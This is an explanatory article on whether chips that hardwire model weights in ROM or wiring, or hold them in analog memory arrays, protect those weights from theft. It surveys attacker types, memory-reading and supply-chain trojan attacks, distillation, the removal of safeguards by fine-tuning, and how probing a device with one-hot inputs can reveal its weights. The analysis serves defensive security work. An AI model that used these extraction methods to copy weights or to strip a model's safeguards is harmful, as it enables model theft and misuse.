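# Model weights fixed in chip circuitry: whether hardwired and in-memory inference chips protect weights from theft

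## What it means to seal a model inside a chip

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of learned numbers, its weights. The processors that run most networks fetch these numbers from a separate memory whenever they need them. A small class of chips avoids this transfer. In some, the manufacturer fixes the weights in the chip's wiring or read-only memory (hardwired weights). In others, a memory array stores the weights as electrical properties of its cells and also does the multiplying and adding (analog in-memory computing). Engineers pursue both designs mainly for speed and lower energy use, because moving weights takes time and energy. People have also begun to argue that these designs should make a model hard to steal, because no server holds a file of its weights.

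*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a survey that compares AI systems with earlier generations of computers, argues that burning a model's weights into silicon would create a "true physical moat". In its account, weights are software that can be copied for almost nothing, so nothing physical protects a company that sells access to a model. The survey draws an analogy with ordinary chips, which it says competitors cannot affordably reverse-engineer from their external behaviour. Even if this is true, a thief who has the chip can also open it.

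As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to extract weights from a commercial hardwired language-model chip. There has been little reason to try. Taalas, a start-up that makes such chips, began with open models that anyone can download, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*. Evidence on whether these chips protect weights therefore has to come from design papers, attacks on other chips and arithmetic.

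### Weights, inference and what a thief gets

Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well. Inference runs the finished network to get outputs. In a typical layer, the processor takes a list of numbers x and computes y = Wx + b, where W is a grid of weights and b is a list of learned offsets, which most people also count as weights. A language model passes its text through many such layers to produce one token (a word or part of a word), then repeats the pass for the next token without changing W. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics processors, notes that one version of a model may serve millions of requests unchanged, often on rented or shared hardware.

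A 2024 study by the US research organisation RAND explains why thieves would want the weights more than anything else an AI company holds. The weights are the product of all the data, computing time and engineering that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights doesn't have to repeat that work, and needs only hardware for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. RAND estimated the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is a much smaller secret that many more employees know, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

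Someone who steals a weight file does not get the training data or the methods for building a successor, but the stolen model works as well for the thief as for its owner. It may even do more, because the thief can remove its safeguards against misuse. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the security firm Irregular, RAND and others, points out that these safeguards often reside in the weights themselves and that a thief can train them away with relatively few examples. The owner also cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

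### Where encryption stops

Companies encrypt model weights, usually keeping the encrypted file on disk and the key in a separate, protected system. When a server starts up, its software proves that it has permission, obtains the key, decrypts the file and loads the unencrypted weights into memory near the processor. They stay there while the service runs because the processor needs them for every token. This encryption therefore protects the weights from someone who steals the disk, but not from someone who can read the running machine's memory.

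This problem is older than modern AI. Tygar and Yee, writing about copy protection when desktop workstations were replacing mainframes, observed that a user could steal an "execute only" program by reading system memory while it ran. *Tessera* (2026) reports a similar attack on neural networks, which recovered 100% of the weights of three small networks from a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for running AI models outside data centres. It used the operating system's own interface to physical memory and did not need to exploit a bug.

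Confidential computing narrows the gap by decrypting the weights only in an isolated area that the processor closes off from the rest of the machine. Researchers have attacked these areas too. Gekker and colleagues note that even the most advanced versions depend on dozens of components, and that an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights.

### From keys to models

Security engineers already have a device that can use a small secret without revealing it. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as "a physical computing device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys" and does cryptographic processing. A web server that needs a digital signature sends a request to the module and gets the signature back. The SSL Store's *What Is a Hardware Security Module?* explains that the server's software never loads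 the private key into its own memory. An intruder on that server can request signatures during the intrusion but cannot copy the key.

RAND recommended that AI companies develop an equivalent device for models, one that stores the weights, uses them for inference and perhaps fine-tuning (further training), and has no function that outputs them. RAND knew of no existing example. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues described a similar "secure weight module" and judged the full version to be several years from production.

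The delay is partly due to size. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes. A model with 8 billion weights, at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, or 125 million times as much, and RAND put frontier models in the terabytes. An HSM can store its key in a small part of a modest chip. An inference device has to compute with a large share of its secret weights for every token, so Gekker and colleagues expect that the tamper-resistant case would have to hold what is effectively a full graphics processor.

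The size of the weights also helps the defender, because terabytes are slow to smuggle out. RAND proposes, among other measures, letting researchers run any code they like next to the weights, provided that the total output stays below, for example, 1 percent of the weights' size per year. But a thief does not need an exact copy. Unlike a cryptographic key, which is useless with one wrong bit, a model often performs decently after every weight is rounded to 4 bits. This is the central point of *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), and RAND advises defenders to assume an effective size no more than a tenth of the real one. The same tolerance for error would help anyone trying to read weights off a chip with imperfect instruments.

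A sealed model also differs from a signing key in what its outputs reveal. Cryptographers design signature schemes so that thieves cannot compute the key, however many signatures they collect. Neural networks were not designed with this property, so every answer carries some information about the model. With enough answers, an attacker can train an imitation, a technique called distillation. Gekker and colleagues say that decades of research made HSM operations provably safe, and that no equivalent body of work exists for limiting this leakage from inference.

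A module can also generate a key internally, so that no outside copy ever exists, and the key's owner can revoke it after a breach. Neither is possible with weights, which come out of a training cluster as readable data before anyone can seal them.

### Sealed is a claim about design

In sealed inference, a device computes with the weights but has no intended way to read them out. A device still counts as sealed if an attacker could find a way to extract them. The secure weight module would be sealed even though its weights are loaded electronically after manufacture, into memory that can be written only once. A hardwired chip may also be sealed, but hardwiring by itself only makes the weights permanent. If the maker leaves a working test connection that reads out the memory, the chip is not sealed.

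Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues (2004), in *Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security*, a paper in theoretical cryptography, separate two properties that everyday talk of "tamper-proof" devices runs together. Hardware is read-proof if an attacker cannot learn the secret stored in it. It is tamper-proof if an attacker cannot change what it stores. (Product descriptions are looser, and a "tamper-resistant" case usually has to stop both.)

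Protecting data from alteration is different from keeping it secret, and data can have either protection without the other. A printed book is nearly tamper-proof because readers cannot alter the edition, but anyone can read it. Some hardwired chips hold their weights in mask ROM, a read-only memory that is also printed. The factory sets its contents using a patterned plate called a photomask, and no software can rewrite them afterwards. This does not prevent theft, because a thief wants to copy the weights and has no need to change them.

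The 2004 paper by Gennaro and colleagues considers a device with a permanent component, which attackers can read but not change, and a separate component, which they can change but not read. It puts public material in the permanent component and the secret key in the unreadable one. Hardwiring a model puts the secret weights in the permanent component, so any claim that they stay secret needs a separate justification.

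Fixing weights in metal prevents one indirect way of extracting them. An attacker who can force a single stored bit to zero can check whether the device's output changes. If it does, the bit was a one, and the attacker can move on to the next bit. Bits fixed in metal can't be forced to zero, although an attacker may still be able to disturb the circuits around them.

### Four attackers

Whether a seal holds depends on who is trying to break it.

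A remote intruder who can run code on the company's machines wants a file containing the weights and a connection fast enough to copy it out. If the production servers contain only sealed chips, they hold no such file, and the intruder has to look for one elsewhere in the company or settle for sending queries to the model.

Someone who controls the host computer has more power. This could be a rogue administrator at a cloud provider or a customer running a licensed model on their own machine. They can read any memory the operating system can reach, which is how *Tessera* extracted the weights from the Jetson. Sealed inference is aimed most directly at this attacker, because the weights never enter the host's memory.

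Someone who holds the chip, whether they bought a product containing it or stole a card from a data centre, can do things that software cannot, such as change its voltage, measure its power use or take it apart. These attacks do not always require expensive equipment. In *Tamper Resistance*, a survey of attacks on security processors, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn describe a widely known trick against one microcontroller, the PIC16C84. Raising the supply voltage during repeated writes to the bit that locked the chip would often clear that bit without erasing the rest of the memory. The trick requires a rewritable lock bit, so it does not apply directly to mask ROM, but it shows that a chip that looks hard to open may still be insecure.

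An insider in the supply chain works for the chip's designer, the factory, or a firm that packages or tests the product, and can act before the chip reaches its owner. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) hid a malicious circuit in a wireless device with an AI accelerator. The circuit leaked the weights within the device's normal radio transmissions, and a nearby receiver pieced them together. The team demonstrated this in hardware with four models. With hardwired weights, an insider may not need a hidden circuit, because the factory must receive the weights in some form to make the chip.

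One organisation can fill several of these roles. An intelligence service might break into a network, buy the chip and recruit an engineer at the factory. RAND warns that heavy investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap somewhere else.

### The argument in four premises

The case for hardwiring as a protection against theft needs all of the following to be true:

1. Software cannot copy the weights.
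2. Physical readout costs more than the weights are worth to the thief.
3. No easier copy exists.
4. The owner can live with frozen weights.

The claim about software is the most plausible, at least for a chip whose data paths lead only from the weights into the arithmetic. If it holds, neither a remote intruder nor someone who controls the host could copy the weights from the chip itself. The chip would not prevent distillation, in which a thief trains an imitation on the model's answers. The imitation is not a copy of the weights, but some thieves would settle for it, and a chip that answers queries quickly would also supply training material quickly.

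The claim about readout compares the cost of extracting the weights with their value, and both depend on the thief. A business rival might pay at most what it would cost to train or license something similar, which falls as better models appear. A state may value the same weights far more highly. It may also pay less to extract them because, as RAND observes of well-resourced attackers in general, they build a capability once and use it many times. If every chip of a given model carries the same weights, a thief can ruin several samples while learning the method and needs to succeed only once.

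The seal covers only the copies of the weights inside the chips. Training leaves a readable version behind, and there may also be backups, research copies and manufacturing files. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route and says they can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Even a hardwired chip that is impossible to read would not protect the weights if they were also stored on a poorly guarded server.

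Freezing the weights affects a chip's usefulness more than its secrecy, but an owner who cannot accept frozen weights will not use the chip. Each new version of the model requires new chips, and the old ones keep the errors and gaps in knowledge they were made with. A company that updates its model every few weeks would probably keep serving the newest version from ordinary memory, where someone who controls the host can still read the weights.

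## How digital chips build weights into their wiring

Whether software can copy weights out of a chip depends on which circuits handle the weights and where the wires from those circuits lead. Some digital designs store the weights in read-only memory right next to the arithmetic circuits and read them a few at a time. In others, each arithmetic circuit can multiply by only one number, so there are no weights to read from memory. Taalas's HC1 is a working chip, while the research designs HNLPU, ITA and BitROM exist only as layouts, simulations and calculations.

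### A memory printed at the factory

A mask ROM is a grid of transistors. A wire called a word line runs along each row and switches it on, and a wire called a bit line runs down each column and carries the stored bits out. To read a row, the chip charges every bit line to a high voltage and then turns on that row's word line. The charge drains through any transistor in the row that the factory connected to its bit line, and that line reads 0. The other lines stay high and read 1. A row of four transistors with connections at the first and third therefore reads 0101. *The Design of a Masked ROM*, by the chip company Tekmos, uses this convention.

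The factory can make the difference in more than one layer of the chip. MSOE's *Memory*, a set of university lecture slides, describes cells in which a small vertical metal plug (a contact or via) makes the connection, and others in which the factory disables a transistor by leaving out part of its silicon.

ROM takes up little space. It can store a bit in one transistor, whereas an SRAM cell, the fast rewritable memory inside processors, can take six, according to *Lookup-table Multiplier Using ROM/Tie-off Cells* (2025). Baas's lecture notes for chip designers rank ROM cells among the densest structures that standard chip manufacturing can produce. ROM also suits mass production. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a history of the technology, puts production of Nintendo's first Super Mario Brothers cartridge at more than 40 million units. The console could read every byte through the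 cartridge's pins, and hobbyists have copied such games for decades.

An inference chip can do without those pins, but it has to use its weights quickly. The array that Tekmos describes delivers 64 bits at a time. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in HC1, takes up at least 24 billion bits at 3 bits per weight. A single 64-bit-wide memory, read a billion times a second, would need almost 0.4 seconds to supply the weights for one token. Designers of inference chips therefore divide the ROM into many small arrays and put arithmetic circuits beside each one.

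*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for BitNet, a type of language model whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1. The circuit needs no multiplier because it can subtract the input from a running total for −1, skip it for 0 and add it for +1.

A BitROM transistor stores two of these weights. Three wires run past each side of it, one for each possible value, and the factory connects each side of the transistor to one of its three wires. To read the weight on the left, the circuit puts a different voltage on each of the left-hand wires, turns the transistor on and measures the voltage that comes through on the right. That voltage identifies the connected wire and so the weight. Two comparators turn the voltage into two bits. One bit controls whether the adding circuit does anything, and the other controls whether it adds or subtracts. The circuit reads the other weight in the same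 way, by driving the right-hand wires and measuring on the left.

Each array has 2,048 rows and 1,024 columns and holds about 4.2 million weights, so a model with a billion weights would need around 240 arrays. Zhang and colleagues completed and verified the layout of one array in a 65-nanometre process, which is about two decades old. The adding circuits and other logic around the memory take up only 4.8% of the array's area.

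BitROM still reads its weights, and each one briefly appears as two bits on the wires between the comparators and the adding circuit. The weights therefore stay inside the chip only if those wires connect to nothing else.

### Multiplying by a fixed number

A chip can avoid the reading step if the weight is built into the multiplier. A general-purpose multiplier has to accept any two numbers, which makes it large. If one of the numbers never changes, most of that circuit is unnecessary.

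Moving a binary number's digits one place to the left doubles it, just as moving a decimal number's digits one place multiplies it by 10. On a chip this needs no logic, because the designer connects each wire one place over. A circuit can therefore multiply an input x by a weight of 7 with two additions, as 4x + 2x + x, or with a single subtraction, as 8x − x. For x = 5, the subtraction gives 40 − 5 = 35. A weight of 0.375 becomes x/4 + x/8, and a weight of zero needs no circuit.

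The finished circuit multiplies by 7 using a subtractor with one set of input wires connected three places over, so the number 7 is not stored anywhere. Someone who knew the layout could work out the weight, but there is no memory address that software could read it from.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (ITA; Li, 2025) proposes building whole language models this way, partly as a barrier to theft. Every layer would have its own circuits, and lists of numbers would flow through them without any program. Li calculates that fixing the weight in a multiply-and-add unit would shrink the unit from 1,180 logic gates to 243.

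Li also tried the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. With 64 multipliers side by side, the fixed versions used 788 of the FPGA's logic blocks and the general ones used 1,425. But a complete small network with 16,384 fixed weights needed 170,502 blocks, more than three times what the FPGA had, while a conventional version needed 11,309. The conventional version has less than one block per weight, so it must reuse the same multipliers for different weights. A hardwired network can't do this, so it needs a separate multiplier for every weight, although each one is smaller.

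This makes ITA's size estimates hard to believe. Li estimates that TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, would fit on a single 520-square-millimetre chip made in a 28-nanometre process. But Li's calculation gives 850 square millimetres, and Li attributes the reduction to "optimized synthesis" without further explanation. The calculation also uses the area of 4 bits of ROM per weight rather than the area of a 243-gate arithmetic unit.

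Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation and showed their arithmetic in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*. They used GPT-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI with about 120 billion weights. Giving each weight its own fixed multiplier and adder would take about 176,000 square millimetres of silicon in a 5-nanometre process. Scaled down to TinyLlama, that is about 1,600 square millimetres, three times Li's figure, even though the 5-nanometre process packs transistors far more densely than the one Li chose.

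Liu and colleagues estimated that hardwiring GPT-oss would cost $6 billion for the photomasks alone. Each mask set can print only a limited area, and every part of the model has different weights, so the factory would need more than 200 sets.

### Sorting the inputs by weight

The design that Liu and colleagues propose instead, the Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Unit (HNLPU), uses far fewer multipliers. A neuron in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If many inputs share the same weight, the chip can add those inputs together first and multiply once. Here is a neuron with six inputs but only three distinct weights:

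| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The usual method takes six multiplications:

(2 × 3) + (−1 × 1) + (3 × 4) + (2 × 2) + (3 × 5) + (−1 × 6) = 30

Grouping the inputs by weight takes three:

2 × (3 + 2) + (−1) × (1 + 6) + 3 × (4 + 5) = 10 − 7 + 27 = 30

The saving grows with the number of inputs to the neuron. A typical neuron in GPT-oss 120B has 2,880 inputs. Its 4-bit weights can take only 16 different values, so 16 multiplications replace 2,880.

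HNLPU simplifies the additions too. Inputs arrive one binary digit at a time, starting with the lowest, so each group only counts how many of its wires carry a 1 at each step. In the group with weight 3 above, the inputs are 4 and 5, or 100 and 101 in binary. The lowest digits contain one 1, the middle digits none and the highest digits two. The sum is therefore (1 × 1) + (0 × 2) + (2 × 4) = 9, which the circuit multiplies by 3.

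An input's weight is now recorded only by which group its wire leads to. Changing a weight from 2 to 3 means running that wire to a different counter. The counters, multipliers and adders can be identical in every neuron.

The groups differ in size from neuron to neuron, so Liu and colleagues give every neuron 106 small counters with 32 places each and use the wiring to assign counters to groups as needed. This provides 3,392 places for 2,880 inputs, leaving 512 spare. Each of the 16 groups can leave at most 31 places empty in its last counter, or 496 in total, so there are always enough counters.

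A chip has transistors in the silicon and layers of metal wiring above them, numbered upward from M1. HNLPU's weights are in the wiring of layers M8 to M11, where the wires are wide enough to print with an older, cheaper kind of lithography. The finest layers, near the silicon, need extreme ultraviolet light, whose masks cost several times as much, but those layers are the same on every HNLPU chip. The chips can share about 60 of the 70 masks, which cuts the estimated mask cost for the whole system to $65 million.

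The complete system has 16 chips of 827 square millimetres each, with a total area of 13,232 square millimetres. Each chip holds a sixteenth of the model's "experts", the sub-networks among which GPT-oss divides its work. A layer has 128 experts and uses 4 for each token, so most of the hardwired circuits are idle at any moment and draw little power. Liu and colleagues estimate that the system would produce 249,960 tokens a second across up to 216 simultaneous conversations, or roughly 1,160 tokens a second for each.

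Nobody has manufactured HNLPU. Liu and colleagues wrote the main circuits in a hardware design language, laid them out with commercial software for a 5-nanometre process and checked that the layout met the design rules and could run at 1 gigahertz. They simulated the links between the chips and the performance of the whole system. This work is good evidence that the wiring fits, because layout software reports areas where the wiring is too crowded. It is weaker evidence for the speed and doesn't show how many of the chips would work after manufacture.

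### A chip that exists

Taalas's HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. The chip is made by TSMC in a 6-nanometre process. It measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area that one set of masks can print, and has 53 billion transistors. The model's 8 billion weights would not fit in SRAM on a chip like this, because even at 3 bits per weight and six transistors per bit, they would need 144 billion transistors.

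*The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic's announcement of HC1, gives a speed of about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. Taalas made that measurement itself, but anyone can check it roughly with a public chatbot, and heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports almost 16,000. To match Taalas's figure for one user, a conventional processor would have to fetch the model from memory 17,000 times a second. At 3 gigabytes each time, that is 51 terabytes a second, about 15 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H100, so HC1 clearly does not fetch the model from memory for each token.

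Taalas gives up some quality for speed. It stores some of the weights in 3 bits and others in 6, and Bajic acknowledges that the model does somewhat worse than it does on graphics processors. A copy taken from the chip would have the same defects.

Taalas has only partly disclosed how HC1 stores and multiplies its weights. It told The Next Platform that the chip combines a mask ROM, which holds the model, with SRAM for data that changes. Bajic also said that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and does the associated multiplication, using a trick the company does not want to publicise. He described the circuit as fully digital.

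One transistor can't multiply two numbers in the ordinary sense. A plausible explanation, which Taalas has not confirmed, is that the chip multiplies each input by every possible weight in advance and uses the transistor only to select a result. If weights could be any whole number from −4 to 3, for example, a shared circuit would turn an input of 5 into −20, −15, −10 and so on up to 15, each on its own wire. The transistor for a weight of 3 would connect to the wire carrying 15. Although HNLPU adds before multiplying and this circuit would multiply before selecting, both would encode the weight as a choice of connection.

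The explanation fits Taalas's disclosure that it changes only two layers of metal to put a new model on the chip. ServeTheHome's *AMD to Acquire Taalas for Model Specific AI Inference Chips* reports that those two layers can also change the dimensions of the model's weight grids.

The ROM may contain positions in a "codebook" rather than the weights themselves, according to XPU.pub's *Taalas Technology to Boost AMD AI Performance and Efficiency*, an analyst's account that is partly guesswork. The codebook is a short table of values that the chip loads when it starts. With 8-bit positions, for example, the table has 256 entries, and each entry can be a 16-bit number. Changing the table would change the value of every weight that refers to it, without changing the ROM. According to XPU.pub, the chip also loads a "layer map", which sets switches between standard blocks of logic.

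Taalas's patents point to more writable parts, though a patent does not show that a company uses the idea. One patent, which users quote in *Chat Jimmy a nearly instantaneous AI chatbot*, a forum discussion of the HC1 demonstration, covers a model stored in "dense but noisy memory", with a smaller rewritable memory for adjustments that compensate for each chip's noise. If a chip worked like this, a thief who copied only its ROM would get a slightly faulty model, though it might still work well enough. Bajic's description of HC1 as fully digital suggests that noise is not a large problem there.

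HC1 also makes HNLPU's size more believable. Taalas has already built HC1, which holds about 9.8 million weights per square millimetre, and HNLPU would hold about 9.1 million. Most of HNLPU's weights are larger than HC1's 3-bit ones, but HNLPU would also use a more advanced manufacturing process.

### Taalas's next chip and its sale to AMD

In February 2026, Bajic announced HC1 and a successor, HC2. HC2 would use a standard 4-bit number format and run a frontier model, with deployment planned for the winter. Taalas told The Next Platform that a next-generation chip would hold up to 20 billion weights. At that capacity, a model with a trillion weights would need at least 50 chips. Each would carry a different part of the model and need its own version of the changeable layers. ServeTheHome points out that a fault in one chip could leave all the others waiting.

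On 6 August, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval and other closing conditions. At that point, ServeTheHome still described HC1 as Taalas's current hardware and a demonstrator. AMD said it would build systems combining Taalas's technology with its own graphics processors, but XPU.pub noted that AMD had disclosed no firm plans and might drop the technology and keep the engineers.

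XPU.pub discusses a combination that would weaken the security argument for hardwired chips. Graphics processors would read the user's prompt, which they do efficiently because they can process many tokens at once, and Taalas chips would generate the answer. But reading a prompt uses nearly the whole model, so the graphics processors would need their own copy of the weights in ordinary memory, where an attacker could look for it without attacking the hardwired chip.

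### What stays outside the fixed part

No language model can run on fixed circuits alone, because it needs writable memory for its KV cache. The cache stores intermediate results for each token so that the model doesn't have to compute them again, and it grows with every token. Models also use an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers before the first layer. The table consists of weights, but hardwiring it brings less benefit because a chip looks up one row at a time instead of multiplying by the whole table. Some designs also accept adapters, small sets of changeable weights that adjust the model's behaviour.

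| Design | Stage | Where the fixed weights are | What stays outside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 (The Next Platform, XPU.pub) | Working chip | Mask ROM | KV cache and adapters in on-chip SRAM; probably codebooks and layer maps, loaded at start-up |
| HNLPU (Liu and colleagues) | Layout and simulation | Wiring in metal layers M8 to M11 | KV cache in 320 MB of SRAM per chip, with the overflow in external memory; embedding tables in external memory; adapters only as future work |
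| ITA (Li) | Calculations and small FPGA tests | Adders and their wiring | KV cache, attention calculations and embeddings, all on the host computer |
| BitROM (Zhang and colleagues) | Verified layout of one array | Connections of the ROM transistors | KV cache, partly on the chip and partly in external memory; adapters of about 0.3% of the model's size |

The KV cache is the least useful of these to someone who wants the weights. It contains traces of users' conversations, so it is a privacy risk, but copying it does not copy the model. HNLPU's embedding tables are part of the model and sit in high-bandwidth memory, the same rewritable type that graphics processors use. An attacker who could read that memory would get the tables but not the layers that do most of the model's computation.

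Anyone can download the Llama model stored in HC1's ROM. If a company customised that model with private data, its only secret weights would be in the adapter, which is small and reaches the chip as an ordinary file.

If HC1 uses codebooks, keeping them secret would do little to protect the weights from a thief who had read the ROM. A codebook for 3-bit weights is a table of eight entries, so a thief who knew the values but not their order would have 40,320 possible orders to try, few enough for a computer to test. The chip would also have to receive the table from somewhere each time it started.

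ITA has a more serious problem. It has no memory that software can read, but its normal operation would still reveal some of its weights, because the host computer takes part in every layer. In Li's design, the host sends the device a list of 4,096 numbers. The device multiplies the list by two grids of weights and returns the results for the host to keep in the KV cache. Someone who controls the host could send a 1 followed by 4,095 zeros, and the results would be the first row of each grid, apart from rounding. Moving the 1 along one place at a time would reveal both grids in the first layer after 4,096 requests. Later layers would take more work, because the device does other calculations before it returns anything, but the host would still see intermediate results from each of them.

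HNLPU keeps these calculations on its own chips, so they are not visible to the host. But the 16 chips exchange partial results over standard links, and someone with physical access to the hardware could try to record that traffic.

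## How analog memory arrays hold and use weights

A hardwired chip leaves the factory with its model inside, whereas an analog in-memory chip leaves blank and has the weights written into its memory cells later. The cells then do the multiplying themselves, so the weights need not appear as bits on a wire, as they briefly do in BitROM. This appears to protect the weights better than a ROM does, though an attacker may be able to read them using the chip's own measurement circuits. The chip needs those circuits to set its cells accurately.

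### Multiplying with voltages

A crossbar is a grid of memory cells with a wire along each row and another down each column. Each cell connects its row wire to its column wire. The chip represents a weight using a cell's conductance, which is how easily the cell lets current through. A digital-to-analog converter turns each input number into a voltage and applies it to a row.

By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage across it, so each cell performs a multiplication. The currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire, which gives the sum of products that a network layer needs. An analog-to-digital converter at the end of the column turns the total into a digital number.

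A conductance can't be negative. Many designs therefore use two cells for each weight, in neighbouring columns, and subtract one column's current from the other's. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, call this differential mapping. Suppose a small layer has to compute:

y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂

y₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂

Let 10 microsiemens (µS) stand for a weight of 1 and 0.1 volts for an input of 1. Inputs of 3 and 2 become 0.3 and 0.2 volts, and the array looks like this:

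| | Column 1, plus | Column 1, minus | Column 2, plus | Column 2, minus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.3 V) | 20 µS | 0 | 0 | 30 µS |
| Row 2 (0.2 V) | 0 | 10 µS | 40 µS | 0 |
| Total current | 6 µA | 2 µA | 8 µA | 9 µA |

The first pair of columns gives 6 − 2 = 4 microamps, and the second gives 8 − 9 = −1 microamp. Multiplying the inputs by the weights and adding the results gives the same answers: 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 = 4 and −3 × 3 + 4 × 2 = −1.

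Real crossbars are larger than this but still small compared with a language model. *LLM Inference on IMC-NoC Architecture with Balanced Dataflow and Fine-Grained Parallelism* (Wang, Chong and Fong, 2026) gives the typical limit as 128 × 128 cells. Even with one cell per weight, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 490,000 such arrays. The chip splits each grid of weights among many arrays and adds up their partial results digitally.

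The arithmetic also provides a way to read the array. With 0.1 volts on row 1 and nothing on row 2, the outputs would be 2 and −3, the two weights that multiply x₁. The same method would expose ITA's weights to its host computer. Anyone who could set the row voltages and see the converters' outputs could read the array one row at a time, so protecting the weights depends on the circuits around the array. Such readings would be imprecise. Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, point out that designers set the converters' range for the combined current of many cells, and that a single cell may produce too little current to register.

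### Cells that keep their weights

Flash, phase-change and resistive cells all keep their conductance when the power is off. A flash cell is a transistor with trapped electric charge, and the amount of charge controls how easily current flows. In a phase-change cell, heat switches part of the material between an orderly state that conducts well and a disorderly one that conducts poorly. A resistive cell (ReRAM or RRAM) has a thin conducting path through an insulator, and applying a voltage grows or shrinks the path. Stopping these changes partway gives intermediate conductances, so a single cell can hold a weight with many possible values.

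SRAM can also do in-memory computing, but it loses its contents without power and takes up more space. Karfakis and Gupta explain that SRAM designs therefore tend to hold only part of a model at a time and reload their arrays as the computation moves through the layers. The start-up EnCharge AI adds up charge on metal capacitors instead of currents through memory cells. In the workshop slides *The 1000X Play for 2035?*, its chief technology officer, Gopalakrishnan, describes the technology as "not weight stationary" and optimised for computing rather than storage. He also argues that phase-change, resistive and flash designs suffer from variability and noise, but his company sells a competing technology.

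A design that reloads its arrays needs a full copy of the model in some other memory, so in security terms it resembles a graphics processor. An attacker can go after that copy and ignore the arrays. The case for analog arrays as a seal applies only to cells that keep their weights, on hardware large enough to hold the whole model. (The drawback is that these cells also keep the model for a thief who unplugs the chip and takes it home.)

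*PRIMAL* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of memory. A language model's main weights are written once into resistive analog arrays, while adapters, which change from task to task, go into SRAM arrays that do digital arithmetic. An owner can adjust the model without rewriting the resistive cells, but each adapter arrives as an ordinary file, as it would on HC1.

PRIMAL exists only as a simulation, with some of the digital circuits laid out in software. The simulated system runs Llama 3 8B at about 308 tokens a second on less than 10 watts. Each 227.5-square-millimetre tile has 1,024 arrays of 256 × 256 resistive cells, for a total of 67 million cells. At one weight per cell, the model would fill about 120 tiles with a total area of about 27,000 square millimetres, compared with 815 square millimetres for HC1, which holds a model of the same size.

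The successor design, *CHIPSMORE* (Chong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), serves several users at once from a single copy of the main weights, whereas other designs duplicate the weights to gain speed. In CHIPSMORE, each group of chips holds a different part of the model, so someone who stole one group would get only that part. The design keeps temporary data out of the resistive cells because writing to them takes a lot of energy and wears them out.

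### Noise, drift and rounding

Analog cells never hold exactly the right weight. The chip nudges each cell towards its target, stops when the cell is close enough, and leaves a small error known as programming noise. IBM researchers measured this noise on a 64-core phase-change chip and fitted a formula to it, which Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees*. The typical error σ of a weight W depends on its size and on the largest weight in its column, M:

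σ = c₀M + c₁|W| + c₂|W|²/M + c₃|W|³/M²

For the larger weights in a column, the four constants are 0.012, 0.245, −0.54 and 0.40. A weight half the size of M then has a typical error of 0.012 + 0.1225 − 0.135 + 0.05, or about 5% of M, which is a tenth of the weight itself. The constants are slightly different for small weights, and a weight one tenth the size of M has a typical error of about 3% of M, or nearly a third of its own value.

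The errors also change over time. Reading the same cell twice gives slightly different currents (read noise), and the conductance of phase-change cells falls after programming (drift). If all the cells drift by a similar proportion, the chip can compensate by multiplying its outputs by a correction factor, but cells that drift unevenly eventually need reprogramming.

The analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) also introduce rounding errors. A 6-bit converter can output only 64 values. If these cover a wide range of currents, small differences between outputs disappear, and if the range is narrow, the converter cuts off large outputs. Better converters take more space and energy. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, describe an "ADC wall", where conversion uses more resources than the analog computation it serves.

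### How large the models are so far

Published tests on real analog chips involve small networks. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, an IBM-led paper, report that tests on recent chips had covered networks with fewer than 50 million weights. Karfakis and Gupta also cite a 2025 demonstration of ALBERT, a compact language model, on a 14-nanometre analog chip. The larger results from 2025 and 2026 are simulations, in which researchers run a model on ordinary processors and add the errors that an analog chip would make:

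| Simulation | Model | Errors added | Accuracy on digital hardware | Analog, unmodified | Analog, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchel and colleagues | Phi-3-mini, under 4 billion weights | Programming noise | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% (retrained) |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | OLMoE, 7 billion | Programming noise | 63.2% | 61.1% | 62.4% (17% of weights moved to digital hardware) |
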